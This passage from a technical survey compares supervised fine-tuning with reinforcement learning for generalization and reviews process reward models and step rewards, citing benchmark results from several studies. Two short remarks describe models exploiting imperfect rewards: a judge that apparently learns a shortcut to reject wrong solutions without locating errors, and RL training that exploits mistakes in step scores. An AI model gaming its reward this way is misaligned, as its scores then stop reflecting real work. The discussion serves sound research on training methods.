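Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested directly whether SFT models ignore the rule. They used versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. As in the earlier study, SFT did well on the trained rules and failed on new ones. When Lin and colleagues renamed Sokoban's four moves, for example to 1, 2, 3 and 4, both models scored 0%.

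In a "fake" version of each test, the prompt stated a new rule but the scoring still followed the old one. On fake Sokoban the SFT models scored 93% and 90%, almost the same as on the real task. They had learned to solve the puzzles but ignored the sentence that named the moves. Llama did the same in the card game, scoring 68% on the fake version and 71% on the trained rule. But Qwen scored 1% on the fake version of the card game and about 24% with two new sets of card values, so it had kept some ability to read the rule.

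Lin and colleagues remedied the Sokoban failure by replacing the names of the moves with four random words in each training example and stating their meaning in the prompt. Accuracy with unfamiliar names rose from 0% to between 84% and 92%. A search program had produced the solutions, so the targets were still as dense as before and as far from the model's own writing.

Harder problems required a different change. Lin and colleagues replaced the bare answers with chains of thought, meaning written reasoning that leads to the answer. To obtain them, they trained Qwen3-8B on each task with RL, sampled 16 responses to each prompt and kept the correct ones. The results for Llama in the card game show what each change contributed:

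| Training | Trained rule | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | Numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Answers, varied prompts | 82% | 64% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| Chains of thought | 96% | 91% | 86% | 80% | 18% |
| Chains of thought, varied prompts | 97% | 93% | 89% | 82% | 23% |
| RL | 92% | 87% | 76% | 65% | 37% |

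Lin and colleagues write that varied prompts resolve the failures that Chu and colleagues found. Their results support this for renamed moves and small card values. But when face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, which is the rule Chu and colleagues tested, varied prompts raised Llama's accuracy only to 6%. That test combines a new rule with arithmetic on larger numbers, and the model needed chains of thought for the arithmetic.

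Denser supervision transferred better in this experiment. But chains of thought and bare answers differ in more than density. The chains came from a model that RL had already trained on the task, and a model that writes out its reasoning can use more computation at test time. The RL runs used the chains too, in ten initial steps of SFT.

Lin and colleagues conclude that SFT can match or surpass RL, and it did in most of their tests. With Llama on five-card hands, however, RL scored 37% and SFT 23%. In Sokoban, RL brought Llama to only 43% on the trained rule, so SFT beating it there means little. The researchers picked each method's best checkpoint by its average across the test conditions, which somewhat inflates all the scores.

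### Which solutions, and how many

A new domain is a bigger change than a new rule in a card game. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained versions of one model on mathematics alone, with either SFT or RL. According to Lin and colleagues' summary, the RL versions improved on other reasoning tasks and on non-reasoning tasks, while SFT often lowered scores on non-reasoning tasks.

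Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, followed this design but varied the SFT data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 competition-style mathematics problems and tested it on twelve benchmarks outside mathematics, from science exams to planning and flight booking. Before this training, the model averaged 33.8 on these benchmarks, and GRPO raised the average to 43.8. For SFT, they took solutions from a stronger model, Qwen3-14B, from the RL-trained model, or from both. Some SFT runs used one correct solution per problem, while others matched the number of rollouts in the RL run, about 138,000.

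| Source of the SFT solutions | One per problem | As many as in RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

On mathematics, all the versions with one solution per problem did about as well as RL, so the differences concern transfer. At matched numbers, SFT on the RL-trained model's solutions equalled RL. The best mixture, with 10% of solutions from Qwen3-14B, was 0.6 points ahead, but this is probably noise, because the standard errors from the test questions alone are about 0.4 and Hou and colleagues didn't repeat the training runs. The 7-point gap between the two sources of solutions is far too large to be noise. The pattern was similar on Qwen3-8B-Base, where SFT on the RL-trained model's solutions scored 42.1, SFT on Qwen3-14B's 39.7 and RL 42.5.

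This recipe still requires running RL first to obtain the solutions for SFT. The experiment shows that a model can gain the transfer seen with RL through ordinary next-token training, which provides a target at every position.

The averages overstate the damage from Qwen3-14B's solutions. The model trained on one such solution per problem scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question, and 0.8% on a variant of it. Guessing would give about 10% on the original, so the model probably wasn't giving its answers in the expected format. On the other ten benchmarks, it averages 41.7, against 37.5 for the untrained model and 44.7 for RL. Excluding the two exams therefore shrinks its gap to RL from 8.9 points to 3.0.

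More data helped for reasons other than extra training. When Hou and colleagues spent the same compute on repeated passes through fewer solutions, the average score outside mathematics fell. Adding solutions that ended in a wrong answer, which made up 71% of the matched sets, also improved transfer. Hou and colleagues suggest that many of these solutions contain sound intermediate steps.

Their main explanation is that larger sets cover more ways of solving problems. They had a language model label the methods in each solution and found 138, from modular arithmetic to proof by contradiction, most of them rare. To test this, they removed the solutions that used rare methods and trained again. On MMLU-Pro, the number of correct answers that used a rare method was 40 with this reduced set and 108 with the full one. The comparison shows that models use rare methods more successfully after training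 on them, but not how much of the overall gain comes from those methods.

A theorem makes the same point for a very simple model with a single attention layer. Each training problem has K correct answers, which stand for K methods, and the problem text contains a cue for each method. In the SFT data, one method is common and the others are rare. Each problem outside the training distribution contains only one of the cues, so only one method works. Let p be the share of a problem's training solutions that use this method. Hou and colleagues prove the following for large K:

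- Both SFT and RL become nearly perfect on the training distribution.
- RL's error on the new problems is at most of the order of 1/K³, whichever methods they require.
- SFT has the same small error if the new problems require only methods with p of at least 1/log K. If they require only methods with p of at most 1/K, SFT gives the correct answer with a probability of at most one half.

Taken literally for K = 100, the thresholds require a method to have a share of at least 22%, so the positive result for SFT covers at most four methods. The theorem does not cover shares between 1% and 22%. It also gives RL an advantage that real training lacks, because the RL learner maximises the exact average reward over all K answers, whereas GRPO must sample a rare method before it can reinforce it. Every answer in this setting is a single token, so the gap between SFT and RL comes entirely from coverage,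 not from the density of the feedback.

### Does RL transfer because it changes the model less?

Another explanation for RL's advantage is that it trains the model on its own samples, which keeps the model closer to where it started. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) use this to explain why RL causes less forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, with dozens of settings for SFT and for GRPO. At equal scores on the new task, the GRPO models did better on unrelated benchmarks, such as those for general knowledge and programming.

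Models forgot more when their KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, was larger. In a small image-classification experiment, a curve fitted to this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods. For the language models, the figure was 71%. Changes in the model's weights or internal activations predicted forgetting much less well.

A reward of 0 or 1 gives the simplest example of why RL should stay close to the original model. Suppose a model solves the fraction problem one time in four. If it discards its wrong solutions and keeps its correct ones in their old proportions, the KL divergence between the new and old distributions, KL(new ‖ old), is log 4, or 1.39. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no distribution with only correct solutions is closer and that, under assumptions that real language models don't strictly satisfy, RL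 converges to the closest such distribution. Now suppose SFT teaches the model to write one textbook solution every time, and the model originally gave that solution a probability of one in a million. The divergence is then log 1,000,000, or 13.8, although both models always get the answer right.

Three of their experiments separate the training method from the distribution it produces:

- In the image task, they calculated which correct labels would move the model least. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL.
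- SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting.
- On the science questions, rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) with fresh samples behaved like GRPO, while a method that used wrong answers from another model as negative examples behaved like SFT.

RFT's targets are as dense as those of SFT on given solutions, which again speaks against density as the cause.

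Forgetting is different from poor transfer, however, because a model can keep all its old abilities and still learn nothing that helps with new problems. Forgetting explains the results on Chu and colleagues' navigation task well, because the model could follow relative directions before SFT destroyed that ability. It explains the results on card hands with larger numbers less well, because the model had little ability there to preserve.

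Lin and colleagues tested the idea on transfer by adding a penalty to the SFT loss that kept the model close to the original. With the strongest penalty on changes to the weights, Llama's accuracy in Sokoban with renamed moves rose from 0% to between 48% and 67%. Accuracy fell from 92% to 77% with the original names, and from 5% to 3% on the hardest puzzles. In the card game, even a mild penalty lowered accuracy on the trained rule by 15 points, and raised accuracy with face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13 from 0% to only 4%. Keeping the model close to the original preserves some of its ability to follow instructions, but also limits its ability to learn the new things that harder problems require.

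Hou and colleagues' results only partly fit the explanation. Solutions from the RL-trained model, which are presumably closer to what the original model would write, transferred better than those from Qwen3-14B. But using nearly ten times as many solutions from the RL-trained model raised the average from 38.7 to 43.7, and there is no obvious reason why the larger set should have moved the model less.

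### How much of the weakness comes from density

Dense targets themselves can explain little of SFT's poor transfer, because transfer changed greatly when experiments kept a target at every token and changed only the wording of the prompts or the source of the solutions. When the test changed the rules, the main problem was narrow data, since solutions from a search program transferred well once the prompts varied. For transfer from mathematics to other domains, the source of the solutions mattered more. A model fine-tuned on 138,000 solutions from Qwen3-14B still scored 7 points below one trained with RL, although part of that gap may come from the format of the fine-tuned model's answers.

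One result fits this account less easily. Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model simple string operations and then trained it to apply one operation to the result of another. After RL on such pairs, the model could handle new pairs and longer sequences of operations. The skill also carried over to a different task once the model had learned that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of this transfer. Both methods used the same problems, so a lack of suitable problems can't explain the difference. But RL also trained the model on its own attempts, including failed ones, so the density of the targets is only one of several possible causes.

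## Step-level reward models and how far their judgements carry

A process reward model (PRM) scores the steps a model has written, whereas worked solutions show the model what to write. Step scores can only help on new problems if they remain reliable there, and the current evidence on this is mixed. A PRM trained on mathematics can choose well among programs, but a mathematics PRM can fail on mathematics when the solutions come from a reasoning model, which writes long exploratory text before it answers.

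Nearly all of this evidence measures only how well the PRM judges solutions. Researchers sample several solutions from a model whose parameters stay fixed, use the PRM to pick one, and count how often the pick is correct. These experiments do not test the effect of using the PRM's scores as a reward to train the model.

### Splitting and labelling a solution

Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned their generator, the model that writes the solutions, to put each step on its own line so that the steps would be easy to separate. Later work often treats a blank line as the boundary. For tasks that use tools such as a calculator or a web search, *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) divides each step further into a thought, a choice of tool and an input for the tool. The boundaries matter because each step gets one label. If the faulty attempt at the fraction problem had "5x = 6x − 7, so x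 = 7" on a single line, one label would cover both the slip and the valid deduction after it.

Lightman and colleagues had labellers mark each step of a solution as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct and easy to verify but doesn't advance the solution. The labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, so that they wouldn't favour one route. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on a 30-question screening test.

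Lightman and colleagues mostly gave the human labellers solutions that the current process reward model (PRM) rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the PRM had to be wrong about at least one step in each. As a result, only 14% of the labelled solutions ended correctly, although 73% of the steps were correct. In a smaller experiment, with a large PRM in place of the human labellers, they estimated that selecting solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful as selecting at random.

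Training then becomes a classification task. If pₜ is the PRM's score for step t, and the label yₜ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, the usual loss is

loss = − Σₜ [yₜ log pₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − pₜ)]

The labels for the first three steps of the faulty attempt are 1, 1 and 0. If the PRM scores these steps 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10, the loss is 0.21. If it scored the incorrect third step 0.90 instead, the loss would be 2.4.

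The outcome reward model (ORM) that Lightman and colleagues trained also makes a prediction at every token, but its target is the same throughout a solution. In the faulty attempt, every token has the target "incorrect", including those in the two sound lines. At test time, the ORM's prediction at the last token is the score for the whole solution.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive, so Math-Shepherd, a widely used method and dataset from 2024, generates step labels by sampling instead. A model writes several continuations from the end of a step, and a program checks their final answers. An undated online explainer, *Process Reward Models*, gives the example of a step from which six of eight continuations reach the correct answer. A soft label records that fraction, 0.75, while a hard label marks the step as good if at least one continuation succeeds.

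Both labels estimate the value of a prefix, not the correctness of its last step. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that a step can lead to a correct answer without being correct.

Suppose that a model recovers from the slip 5x = 6x − 7 in one continuation out of ten, by getting x = 7, checking it, finding that 7/14 isn't 2/5, and going back to reach 14. The chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so the hard label will mark the slip as good more often than not. With sixteen continuations the chance rises to 81%, so extra sampling makes the label worse. The soft label averages 0.1, which seems more sensible, but a correct step in a difficult solution also averages 0.1 if the same model can finish from there only one time in ten. More sampling won't separate the two cases.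 The labels also depend on which model writes the continuations, since a stronger one will repair more slips.

Flawed reasoning seldom leads to a correct answer in ordinary mathematical solutions. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used a strong language model to compare solutions with reference answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and found that correct answers with flawed reasoning were extremely rare for every model tested. This supports the use of labels on whole solutions. It gives less support to hard labels, because the sampling starts from the flawed step and needs only one success. Flawed reasoning is also common behind correct answers that are easy to guess. When models had to choose the better of two responses and explain why, the same paper found flawed explanations behind correct choices at a rate of 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for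 a 7-billion-parameter model.

Results on ProcessBench give an indication of how much the source of the labels matters. The benchmark tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or report that there is none, and its F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones. Fan and colleagues list results for two PRMs built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one trained on Math-Shepherd's sampled labels and the other on PRM800K, the human labels that Lightman and colleagues collected.

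| Problems | Sampled labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school) | 62.5 | 68.2 |
| MATH (competition) | 31.6 | 62.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 13.7 | 50.7 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 7.7 | 44.3 |
| Average | 28.9 | 56.5 |

The gap is small on school problems and very large on harder ones. Sampling should work worst where the model often reaches a wrong answer even after correct steps. But the two datasets also differ in their solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

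Filtering can improve the labels. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept only solutions in which several language models agreed on where the error was. A PRM trained on 400,000 of the filtered examples chose solutions better than PRMs trained on the same number from PRM800K or Math-Shepherd. Fan and colleagues also report a score of 78.3 on ProcessBench for a PRM trained on both sampled labels and a stronger model's judgements, but that PRM has 72 billion parameters.

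### Labels by program, critiques, and one score per solution

A program can avoid noisy labels by creating the error itself. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, start from a correct chain of logical deductions, insert a mistake at a chosen step and recompute everything after it. For most types of error, a theorem prover checks that the false conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps. A language model then turns the chain into ordinary prose. The method gives the exact location of the first error, but the PRM is trained only on the kinds of mistake in the templates.

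Other PRMs write a critique before they give a verdict. For the slip in the fraction problem, the critique might expand 2(3x − 7) to 6x − 14 and compare that with the line in the solution. Zheng and colleagues give a common way to turn the verdict into a score. If q(yes) and q(no) are the model's raw scores for the words "yes" and "no" after the critique, then

score = exp q(yes) / [exp q(yes) + exp q(no)]

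Critiques let the PRM work through a step, but they require much more computation. In one of Fan and colleagues' experiments, the judge generated about 1,800 tokens per solution with reasoning and 48 without.

Ranking solutions by the product of their step scores penalises longer solutions, since four steps at 0.95 give 0.81 and twenty give 0.36. Taking the minimum instead gives 0.95 in both cases. The choice made little difference for Lightman and colleagues. When their process reward model picked from 1,860 solutions per problem, it chose a correct one for 78.2% of MATH problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

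### Choosing among sampled solutions

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) was the first detailed comparison of feedback on each step (process) with feedback on the final answer (outcome). On school word problems, the two led to similar rates of wrong final answers, and process feedback mainly improved the reasoning.

Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, harder problems and far more step labels, and found that process supervision also produced more correct final answers. They suggest that the earlier study had too few step labels to show this advantage. However, their main comparison didn't isolate the effect of process supervision. The ORM's training set was about ten times as large as the PRM's and contained different solutions, because the PRM's data consisted mainly of convincing wrong answers.

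They therefore ran a controlled version with smaller models. The large PRM labelled the same solutions both step by step up to the first error and with a single verdict that was positive only if every step was correct. The two kinds of label differed only in whether they showed where the error was. The judge trained on step labels chose better solutions at every training set size. This is strong evidence that denser labels produce a better judge, at least on problems like those in training.

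Lightman and colleagues tested the large judges on exams published after the generator's pretraining data was collected. The generator produced 100 solutions per question. The baseline was majority voting, which picks the most common final answer.

| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
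| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

AP exams test advanced school subjects, and the AMC is a mathematics competition. The PRM came first on all of them, though its lead over the ORM on the AMC was only three or four questions. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams but better on the AMC, whose questions are the most similar to its training problems. This suggests that the PRM's judgement transferred better, but the two models had different training data here too. The controlled comparison didn't include the new exams, so it can't show whether the denser labels caused the difference.

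These results don't show whether step feedback makes the generator transfer better, because Lightman and colleagues deliberately left reinforcement learning out of the study. The 72.9% figure comes from a reward model picking one of 100 attempts by a fixed generator, which was not trained on the reward model's feedback.

Nath and colleagues found a similar advantage for step labels in tool use. Their PRMs were 19% better than ORMs at picking a correct solution when an untuned model had written the attempts, and 11% better when a fine-tuned model had written them. A language model provided the training labels.

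### From mathematics to other subjects

A more demanding test of transfer uses a judge on a subject for which it had no step labels. Chen and colleagues trained one PRM on mathematical solutions and another on programming solutions, both starting from the 72-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-72B. Each then chose among finished programs from three generators. Averaged over four programming benchmarks, the results were:

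| Generator | One attempt | Majority vote | Mathematics PRM | Code PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 54.1 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 60.8 | 62.8 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 | 65.2 |

With every generator, the mathematics PRM did at least as well on average as the code PRM. The code PRM did better on some benchmarks. With QwQ, for example, it scored 3.4 points higher on MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks.

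It's less clear how much of this ability came from the mathematical step labels. Qwen2.5-72B had presumably seen a lot of code in pretraining, and the comparison doesn't include a version of it without PRM training. The mathematics PRM was also trained on carefully filtered data. If the code PRM's labels were poor, the mathematics PRM could easily match it even if little had transferred from mathematics.

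Chen and colleagues also compared the solutions that the PRMs selected by how strongly each one activates the parameters of a reference model. Selected solutions to mathematics and programming problems resembled one another more than unselected ones did (30.95 against 26.75). They take this as a sign that PRMs detect reasoning patterns common to both subjects, but favouring a certain writing style in both could produce the same result.

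Transfer from logic to mathematics was much weaker. Chi and Wang trained Llama-3.1-8B on their artificial logic errors and tested it on ProcessBench. The model's F1 score rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and to 19.2 with 20,000. The improvement with more data is encouraging, but 19.2 is still poor, and part of the gain may come from learning the task's format. The same method improved selection on logic benchmarks more convincingly, from an average of 52.8% to 59.1%.

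### Why reasoning models are harder to judge

In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) kept the subject the same but changed the kind of model that wrote the solutions. They used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM to guide seven models through mathematics problems. At each step, the model proposed five continuations, and the one the PRM scored highest became part of the solution.

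This guidance helped four standard mathematical models, raising accuracy by more than a relative 70% in the best case. It did not help three reasoning models (Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B) and lowered accuracy by up to 14%. Reinforcement learning alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because DeepSeekMath, one of the models that benefited, had also been trained with it, though it had not learned to write long exploratory reasoning.

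Dontsov and colleagues argue that the PRM reacts to the style of reasoning models rather than to their mathematics. They used linear regression to predict its scores from its internal activations. This worked only from the middle layers on for standard solutions, but it already worked well at the second layer for text from reasoning models, before the PRM could have analysed much of the content. They also found 50 internal features that were more active on text from reasoning models, 40 of which responded to things like spacing, punctuation and special characters.

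The regression results are the better evidence. The feature search selected features that distinguish two kinds of text, so many were bound to reflect formatting. A feature can also be active without affecting the score. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, similarly question the common assumption that scores remain reliable when a solution's structure changes but its final answer doesn't.

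These findings are compatible with the successful transfer from mathematics to code. A change of subject may leave the form of a solution largely intact, with short steps that each advance towards the answer. But even on a familiar mathematics problem, a reasoning model may try an approach, reconsider it and start again. Training on tidy solutions gives a PRM few examples from which to learn the difference between a useful false start and a mistake.

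The two studies also used their judges differently. Chen and colleagues used their PRMs to compare complete programs, so one misjudged step would not necessarily change which program was chosen. Dontsov and colleagues' PRM was used after every paragraph to choose how the solution continued. Over a trace of 200 paragraphs, a slight bias towards confident-sounding text could repeatedly steer the model away from checking its work.

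One of Chen and colleagues' generators, QwQ-32B-Preview, is a reasoning model. The mathematics PRM beat majority voting by 4.7 points on the 7-billion-parameter generator and 2.4 on the 32-billion one, but only 1.1 on QwQ. This fits the idea that reasoning models are harder to judge and that choosing among finished solutions limits the effect of misjudgements. Researchers would need to use the same PRM in both ways on the same reasoning model to confirm this. The studies also used different PRMs, and Dontsov and colleagues tested only one.

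Less extreme changes of generator seem to cause fewer problems. In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024), reward models trained on solutions from a weaker model, Mistral-MetaMath-7B, still helped select better solutions from a much stronger one. The outcome reward models (ORMs) lost accuracy with some unfamiliar generators.

### Step judgement learned from outcomes

A judge can also learn to find errors without step labels to train on. Fan and colleagues give a language model a problem and a finished solution. The model writes out its reasoning, labels each step as valid or invalid and predicts whether the final answer is correct. The reward is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise, and a version of GRPO applies the resulting advantage to everything the model wrote. Its step labels don't affect the reward directly, but checking the steps carefully should make the prediction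 more accurate, so training should reinforce it.

Using 3,200 solutions and their outcome labels, this method raised the ProcessBench score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 63.8 to 77.7 and that of the thinking version from 60.3 to 85.2. Both scores are far above the 56.5 of the PRM trained on human step labels, although their base models are newer than that PRM's. Two annotators examined 60 of the Instruct model's judgements and found that it had located the first error correctly in 47 and had also explained it correctly in 38 of those.

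Most of the gain depended on the written reasoning, since a version that gave only labels gained 0.7 points, against 13.9 with reasoning. When Fan and colleagues instead trained the same Instruct model with outcome rewards to solve mathematics problems, its ProcessBench score fell from 63.8 to 62.8. This is another reason to keep results for judging separate from results for problem-solving.

Better error-finding also improved the choice of solutions only slightly. After training, the thinking model gained 24.9 points on ProcessBench, but its accuracy when picking one of eight solutions rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%. Majority voting scored 67.8%, and a perfect judge would have scored 78.1%.

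The method can also stop working partway through training. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, predictions of the outcome improved quickly, but the ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. A version first trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved on both measures and then levelled off. Fan and colleagues suggest that the weaker model found a shortcut, learning to recognise that a solution was wrong without working out where. In the fraction problem, a judge could substitute x = 7 into the original fraction, get 1/2 instead of 2/5 and correctly reject the solution without noticing the slip.

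Their theoretical argument doesn't exclude this. It gives a lower bound on how much the judge's reasoning reveals about which steps are correct:

information about steps ≥ H(outcome) − H(error) − H(outcome given steps)

H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome before the judge starts to reason, the second depends on how often the judge's final prediction is wrong, and the third is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the correctness of every step is known. If half of the solutions are correct and nothing helps predict the outcome beforehand, the first term is 1 bit. An error rate of 10% subtracts 0.47 bits. If the third term is 0.1 bits, the reasoning must contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits of information about the steps.

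Finding the first error among ten steps, or establishing that there is none, can take up to 3.5 bits of information. A judge that detects only that something went wrong satisfies the bound, because that fact is information about the steps. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge will locate errors just because it predicts outcomes accurately.

When a model uses tools, steps and outcome are less closely connected. The model may fail because it never made a necessary search, even though none of the steps it took was wrong. In these tasks, training on outcomes raised average accuracy in finding the first error by 2.5 to 5.4 points, depending on the model. To limit the decay, Fan and colleagues recommend stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and the judge's responses become shorter, which requires no step labels.

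## Step rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses step scores to change the model itself, not only to choose among its solutions, so the model can learn to exploit any mistake in the scores over thousands of updates. In the best-controlled comparison so far, a step reward made each update slightly more effective but required far more compute than the improvement justified. Other studies report gains, often without counting the extra compute. Almost none of them tests whether step rewards help on unfamiliar kinds of task.

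### How a step score enters the update

In GRPO, all tokens in a rollout share the rollout's advantage, A. A step reward adds a second term, w, that differs from step to step:

credit of a token = A + α × w

The weight α sets how much the step reward counts. In a group where one rollout in four succeeds, the faulty attempt at the fraction problem has an advantage of −0.58. The credits of its four steps were +0.25, +0.25, −0.75 and 0, so with α = 1 the steps receive −0.33, −0.33, −1.33 and −0.58. The update still discourages the two good steps, but less than it would without step credits, and it discourages the slip more than twice as strongly. With α = 3, the good steps receive +0.17 and the slip −2.83. If all four rollouts fail, A is zero and the update depends only on the step credits.

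The step scores can come from several sources, which differ mainly in what they cost and how they can go wrong:

| Source | Score for a step | Extra cost during training |
|---|---|---|
| PRM | Estimated probability that the step is correct | A second model reads every rollout |
| Sampled continuations | Change in the share of continuations that succeed | The model writes all the continuations |
| Learned critic | Change in predicted success | Fitting a small predictor to the model's internal activations |
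| Implied reward | Log ratio of two models' token probabilities | Two models read every rollout, and one of them needs training |

A program checks the final answers of sampled continuations, so there is no judge for the model to exploit. A PRM or a critic takes much less compute to run but can make systematic errors.

Implied rewards need no step labels either. Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, call their version PRIME. They train a language model as an outcome reward model, but define its score for a solution as a sum over tokens:

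token reward = β × log [π_reward(token) / π_ref(token)]

Here π_ref is a fixed reference model and β is a constant. Suppose that after "5x = 6x −" the reference model gives "7" a probability of 0.8 and "14" a probability of 0.2, while the reward model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. With β = 1, the reward is −0.98 for writing "7" and +1.25 for writing "14". Training fits only the sum of the token rewards to the outcome, so how well individual token rewards locate an error has to be tested by experiment.

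This works only if the reward model is separate from the model in training. Singh and colleagues tried using the log ratio between the model in training and its reference as the step reward. They took the part of the resulting update that no reweighting of whole rollouts could produce, and compared it with an independent estimate of the direction that raises accuracy. The cosine was −0.01, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When they used sampled continuations instead of the log ratio, it was 0.84. The test doesn't cover PRIME, whose reward model learns from outcomes.

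### One reward at three budgets

Singh and colleagues designed their study to examine the downsides of step rewards. They did 1,668 training runs on six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, but only the four Qwen models received step rewards. The other runs tested ways of choosing training problems. Before each study, they wrote down their hypotheses, main comparisons and margins for calling two methods equivalent. They kept these plans in their own repository rather than a public registry, so file dates are the only evidence of when they wrote them.

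The models trained on the harder MATH problems with numerical answers and were tested on 200 other MATH problems. To compute the step reward, the researchers cut each rollout at five points and sampled four continuations from each, adding 20 partial solutions per rollout. Each segment's credit was the change in the share of successful continuations.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this reward slightly outperformed plain GRPO when both had the same number of updates, but it ended 14.3 points behind at equal tokens and also trailed at equal training time. Only the equal-token comparison was planned in advance, and the researchers label the other two exploratory.

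The reversal occurs because generating continuations used most of the tokens, which left enough for only 50 updates with the step reward, compared with 584 for plain GRPO. To break even, each step-reward update needed to be about eleven times as useful as a plain GRPO update, but it was 1.56 times as efficient according to the paper's gradient measurements.

The gap is smaller when measured in training time, because some tokens take longer to process than others. Software can generate continuations in large batches, and the model never trains on them. The same number of tokens took 0.14 hours with the step reward and 0.43 hours with plain GRPO, which spent most of its time on updates.

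Fewer continuations lost less. Twelve new pairs of runs gave these differences from plain GRPO, in points:

| Continuations per cut | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| 2 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 1 | −6.8 | −2.2 |

Even a single continuation per cut used 70% of the tokens. The learned critic needs no continuations. The version that credits each segment with the change in predicted success finished 0.4 points behind plain GRPO at equal tokens, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A simpler version, which subtracts the prediction from the final reward, finished 0.7 points ahead. But fitting the critic lengthened training by almost a quarter, and at equal training time the first version was 1.2 points behind GRPO and the second was 0.7 points behind.

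Because the token budget stopped training with the step reward after only 50 updates, several variants were also trained for as long as plain GRPO took to use up its budget, with a higher limit on solution length. The reward with four continuations still trailed by 3.3 points. With one continuation, it trailed by 1.1 points, with an uncertainty range from a 2.8-point loss to a 0.5-point gain. The version with one continuation may therefore match plain GRPO at equal training time, but no variant showed an advantage.

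The length limit also affected the 14.3-point gap. The original set-up limited solutions to 380 tokens, which cut off 73% of the untrained model's attempts. Each run therefore learned partly to finish within the limit, which favours a method that makes many updates that each use few tokens. With a limit of 768 tokens, the gap at equal tokens shrank to 6.6 points. On the three Qwen3 models it was between 8 and 10 points, so the direction of the result is secure, but its size depends on the set-up.

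The same compute can also be used to choose better problems. Singh and colleagues trained the model on problems it had about an even chance of solving, as predicted from a single reading of each problem. With the same number of tokens, this added 0.8 points to the score of Qwen2.5-1.5B and 1.7 points to that of Qwen3-0.6B. Doubling the learning rate of plain GRPO gave as large a gain on the smaller model, which shows that an apparent gain of one or two points can easily come from an untuned baseline.

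### What the matched comparison leaves open

The study covers small models, short training runs and mathematics. The researchers tested prompt selection on a second set of school problems that the models hadn't trained on, but the step-reward comparisons include no test of far transfer. These comparisons show that the step reward is an inefficient way to improve on MATH, but they don't show that it makes a model generalise worse.

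The results do not apply to every step reward either. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad et al., 2025), which also estimates step values from continuations, reported the opposite ranking. Singh and colleagues themselves say that it reached the best accuracy of PPO (an older reinforcement learning method with a learned value predictor) up to three times faster, and that it also beat GRPO. VinePPO took nine samples at every reasoning step and started from models already fine-tuned on the task. Singh and colleagues adapted its main idea but not its full method.

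A more basic limitation is that the continuations came from the model being trained. Averaged over many rollouts, these step rewards push the model in the same direction as the outcome reward, but make the update less noisy. Step rewards based on a different model's continuations can push it in a new direction. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur et al., 2025) defines a step's reward as how much the step changes the probability that another model, the prover, succeeds when it continues from there.

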